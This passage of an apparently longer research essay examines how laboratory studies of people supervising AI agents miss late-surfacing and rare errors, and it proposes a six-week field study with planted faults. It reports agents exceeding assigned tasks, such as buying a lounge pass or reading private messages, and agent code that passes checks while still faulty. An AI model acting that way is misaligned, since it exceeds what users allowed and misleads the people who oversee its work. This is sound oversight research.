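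*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 students who regularly used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot but had never worked with an agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with the agent OpenHands, on tasks such as fixing a bug in an open-source plotting library. The students solved 60% of the tasks with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Correct solutions took about 12 minutes of a student's time with the agent, not counting the time the agent worked alone, and about 25 minutes with Copilot.

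*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) examined whether people stop an agent that does more than they asked. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions in about 11 minutes. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these. Those who first wrote their own standing rules blocked about 40%, mainly because they told the agent to ask permission in most cases and then approved most of its requests.

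In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a hidden fault that the checks did not detect. Participants repaired 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

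None of these participants worked on a project of their own or had a chance to check the result on a later day.

| Study | What participants worked on | Git history | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Simulated accounts and bookings | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Supplied code | Only what came with the supplied projects | Participants could run the code |
| Yan | A simulated inbox, calendar and trip | None | None |
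| Dissanayake and colleagues | Single functions in supplied code | None in the study's interface | Supplied checks, which the hidden faults passed by design |

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 proposed actions, using one of four versions of the prompt. That design can show which prompt leads to better decisions, but not what happens after a bad decision.

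### The session ends before late errors surface

Let F(t) be the share of errors that someone notices within time t. During a session of length s, people can notice at most a share F(s) of the errors made. Suppose the detection delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 72 hours, so that F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/72), with t in hours. If every error happens at the start of a one-hour session, people notice 1 − e^(−1/72), or about 1.4%, of the errors before it ends. If errors are spread evenly over the hour, the share is about 0.7%.

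An exponential distribution is convenient for calculation but probably wrong for agents, since people notice some errors at once and others after months. Suppose that users notice 60% of errors within minutes and the other 40% after three weeks on average. A one-hour session then shows about 60% of all errors, but almost all of these belong to the quick group. The session gives almost no information about the slow errors, for which later checks matter most. Real delays can exceed a session. Some of the errors that Zhao and colleagues traced became visible within the agent's run, but in accepted code, half of the early fixes came after the first week.

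Whether anyone notices an error can also depend on where the task stops. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes people watching an agent operate websites. Many missed quick actions such as adding an item to a shopping cart. One expected a single item in the cart and noticed only on the way to checkout that there were four. If the task had ended once the items were in the cart, this person would probably have missed the error.

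### Severe errors are rare

If one session in 1,000 contains a severe error, the chance that at least one of 30 participants encounters one is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. The researchers would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With the three-day average delay before discovery, the chance that one of the 30 both encounters a severe error and discovers it within the hour is about 1 in 2,400.

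Researchers therefore plant errors, which makes them far more common than in everyday work. Four of the six tasks in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues contained a fault, and seven of Yan's 18 actions went too far. Participants may learn to expect errors. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the share of hidden faults that participants repaired rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the rise. The instructions had also warned that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality, a reminder few people get in everyday work.

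Attention may fade just as quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second group had only six people. But if a single success makes people less alert, someone whose agent has worked well for 200 sessions is probably less alert than any laboratory participant.

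### Habits, other people and personal stakes

A single laboratory session is too short for habits to form. None of the participants in Chen and colleagues' study had used a coding agent before, and those in Yan's study answered at most 18 prompts. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and people use auto-approve more over hundreds of sessions.

Yan's results may also depend on the short session. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Being asked is little trouble on a day that lasts 11 minutes. After a month of prompts, some might switch to "allow", and others might choose "never" after an unpleasant surprise.

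The participant is also the only person who checks the agent's work. In one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's function kept a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds, and participants repaired this fault in 75% of cases. In a real business, a colleague's test might have caught the rest, as might a member who had received a refund and still saw the old balance. Participants repaired the hardest fault in the study in only 8% of cases, and it too might have been repaired more often if several people had looked at the code over several weeks.

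Participants in a laboratory session also have nothing of their own at stake. One participant in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues said they put in less effort because "these tasks felt low stakes". To motivate participants, the researchers offered a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, which is small compared with a lost flight or an unpaid debt.

Owning the work changes what people know as well as how hard they try. The developer in the payment example would recognise `disputes.csv` in a list of deleted files because she wrote it, while a participant would be unfamiliar with the file. Most of Yan's participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach because nobody had assigned it. People planning their own trip would know whether they wanted that call.

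### The bias runs both ways

A laboratory study can make people look worse at supervising agents than they are. In one task set by He and colleagues, the agent had to make two currency exchanges, but its plan merged them into one step and it made only one. None of the participants who had to accept the agent's plan ended up with a correct result. That result is fair for the session, but someone with a real bank account would probably have noticed the wrong balance within days and made the second exchange at a slightly different rate. Similarly, a developer who approves a faulty edit when prompted may find it in the diff the next morning.

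A single session can also overstate how well people do. Chen and colleagues counted a coding task as correct if the final code did what the description asked. Such code can still break something the description never mentioned, as some of the test-passing changes in METR's review did. The study would count the task as a success even if the fault surfaced a month later.

These two errors don't simply cancel out, and they can reverse a comparison between two ways of working. The table uses invented figures for 100 agent errors under each way of working.

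| | Approve each action | Auto-approve, then read the diff |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped at the prompt | 30 | 0 |
| Errors found later in the diff | 28 of the remaining 70 | 70 of 100 |
| Errors found in total | 58 | 70 |

A study that ends with the session measures only the first row, so approving each action looks better, although it finds fewer errors in the end. The final comparison depends on the assumption that people who skip prompts read diffs more carefully. If they found only 50 of the 100 errors in the diff, approving each action would find more errors overall. Wu and colleagues found no sign of such a trade-off in their survey, but they asked each developer only once.

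Laboratory results are much more accurate for irreversible actions. The actions that Yan's participants should have blocked included reading bank transactions and private messages, and announcing publicly that the user was travelling. A later check can't make that information secret again, so a missed prompt is a real failure. The lounge pass is different because a refund might be possible and the user could lose at most $25.

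### What the laboratory can do

Unlike most field researchers, laboratory researchers know which errors occurred. A company's records show how many changes developers reverted, but not how many faults nobody found. Dissanayake and colleagues planted every fault, so they could follow each of the 71 hidden ones and see where checking failed.

In 65 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. In 40 of these, they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements, and in 35 their checks produced evidence of the fault. They recognised the fault in 30 cases and repaired it in 26. Less targeted checking led to two more repairs. The most common reason a fault went unrepaired was therefore that participants checked in the wrong place, for example by rerunning the supplied example. Detecting this from a usage log would require a record of where the faults were.

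Researchers can also assign people to conditions at random in a laboratory. In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval, users chose the mode themselves. Yan initially assigned participants at random, so their preferences could not explain the difference between groups. He later added people only to the group that wrote rules, which slightly weakens that conclusion.

Planting faults has its own weakness, because the results depend on which faults the researchers choose. Repair rates of 8% and 75% in the same study suggest that a different set of six tasks could have produced a very different average.

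### A later task that revealed a hidden cost

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) show how much a study can gain by continuing after the first task. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website. One group had an agent that edited the code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. If the study had ended there, its results would have clearly favored the agent.

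The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as what a function did, mostly without seeing it. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features to their website, including a button to restart the game, and this time both groups had only the chatbot. The researchers had not mentioned either task beforehand, so the students had no special reason to study the agent's code.

Students who had used the agent scored much lower on the questions, and their large lead from the first task mostly disappeared in the last one. They still did slightly better on average, but they had started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse. This adjustment is debatable, since better code is one of the benefits of using an agent. The safer conclusion is that the agent's advantage shrank and its users understood their code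 less well.

A developer who doesn't understand how her program works is less likely to notice a faulty line when she later reviews a diff. Among the agent users, those who accepted edits automatically got 62% of the questions right, compared with 78% for those who accepted them file by file. But these groups had only six and seven people, and the file-by-file group had also done better on a quiz before the study.

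The study lasted about two hours, and the final task came minutes after the first rather than weeks. Outside the study, most developers would also still have their agent when they had to extend their code. Balepur and colleagues suggest testing longer-term effects with a comprehension quiz after every few projects.

### Existing studies over months

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI system. The researchers held workshops and gave the tutors similar questionnaires several times. The study shows that researchers can follow AI supervision for a whole term, but the questionnaires covered motivation and usability, not how many errors the tutors found.

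Ferris and Bonilla examined six months of records from the healthcare platform and found that several programs meant to monitor its backups checked only whether intermediate steps had happened, not whether a usable backup existed. In a one-hour session, such a monitor would have reported no problem. But a study of past records can include only the errors that someone eventually noticed.

### A study that could observe the practice

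To measure how well after-the-fact checking works, researchers need real projects and known errors. For example, they could follow 40 developers for six weeks as they work in their own repositories with their usual agents. Occasionally, a small program would add a harmless fault to the agent's work. It might reverse the order of a list in an internal report, add a file nobody asked for, or remove an untracked file after saving a copy elsewhere.

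The researchers would need consent from the participants, their employers and the colleagues who work on the same code. The tutor study shows one way to protect people who are affected but not taking part directly. Its researchers told the students that tutors would review their conversations, removed names, and let students keep their data out of the study. Researchers should not place faults in code that handles payments, security or personal data, and the program should remove any remaining fault before the code goes live.

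Planted faults also have to be infrequent, or participants will start looking for them. With eight faults per person and three agent sessions on each of 30 working days, about one session in 11 would contain a planted fault. That is far more often than severe errors occur in the earlier example, but much less often than four tasks in six. The 40 developers would encounter 320 planted faults in 3,600 sessions. If severe errors occur in one session in 1,000, there would also be three or four that nobody had planted. Researchers could describe these, but there would be too few for a comparison.

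For each fault, the researchers would record when it entered the project, when someone noticed it and what revealed it, such as an approval prompt, a diff, a failing test, a colleague's review or a later task that went wrong. The git history alone is not enough, because a developer may rewrite a faulty line without noticing the fault. The researchers would have to ask the developer, but asking about one fault reminds her that there may be others. A short weekly interview about several changes, most of them without faults, would draw less attention to the faults.

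Each developer could work for three weeks with approval prompts and three weeks with auto-approve, in random order. Comparing developers with themselves is useful because they differ so much in how much freedom they give an agent. But habits from the first three weeks may carry over, so the researchers should also compare the two groups on those weeks alone. With 160 faults under each setting and about half found, the margin of error for each setting would be roughly eight percentage points, or somewhat more because results from the same person tend to be similar.

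Researchers should keep observing after they stop adding faults. Suppose they add faults at a steady rate over six weeks, and the faults take three weeks on average to find, with exponentially distributed delays. If the study ends at six weeks, about 57% of the faults will have been found. Another six weeks of observation without new faults raises this to about 94%.

Some faults will still leave the study early, for example because the code is about to go live, and counting them as missed would underestimate how many developers find. The Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for this, assuming that the removed faults were about as hard to find as the others. Suppose that developers find 50 of 100 faults by day 10, the program then removes 20 others before a release, and developers find 15 of the remaining 30 by day 20. Half of the faults survived the first ten days, and half of those still in the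 code survived the next ten, so the estimate is that developers find 75% within 20 days. Counting the removed faults as missed would give 65%.

Consent remains a problem because people who know that a study plants faults may check more carefully than usual. Researchers could test for this by including a comparison group that agrees only to have its work recorded, then comparing how often each group opens diffs and runs tests. The design also can't show how many planted faults customers would have caught, because the program removes them before customers see them. Researchers can't plant a real payment or send a false notice to 1,900 people, so simulated accounts like Yan's are still safer for testing such actions.
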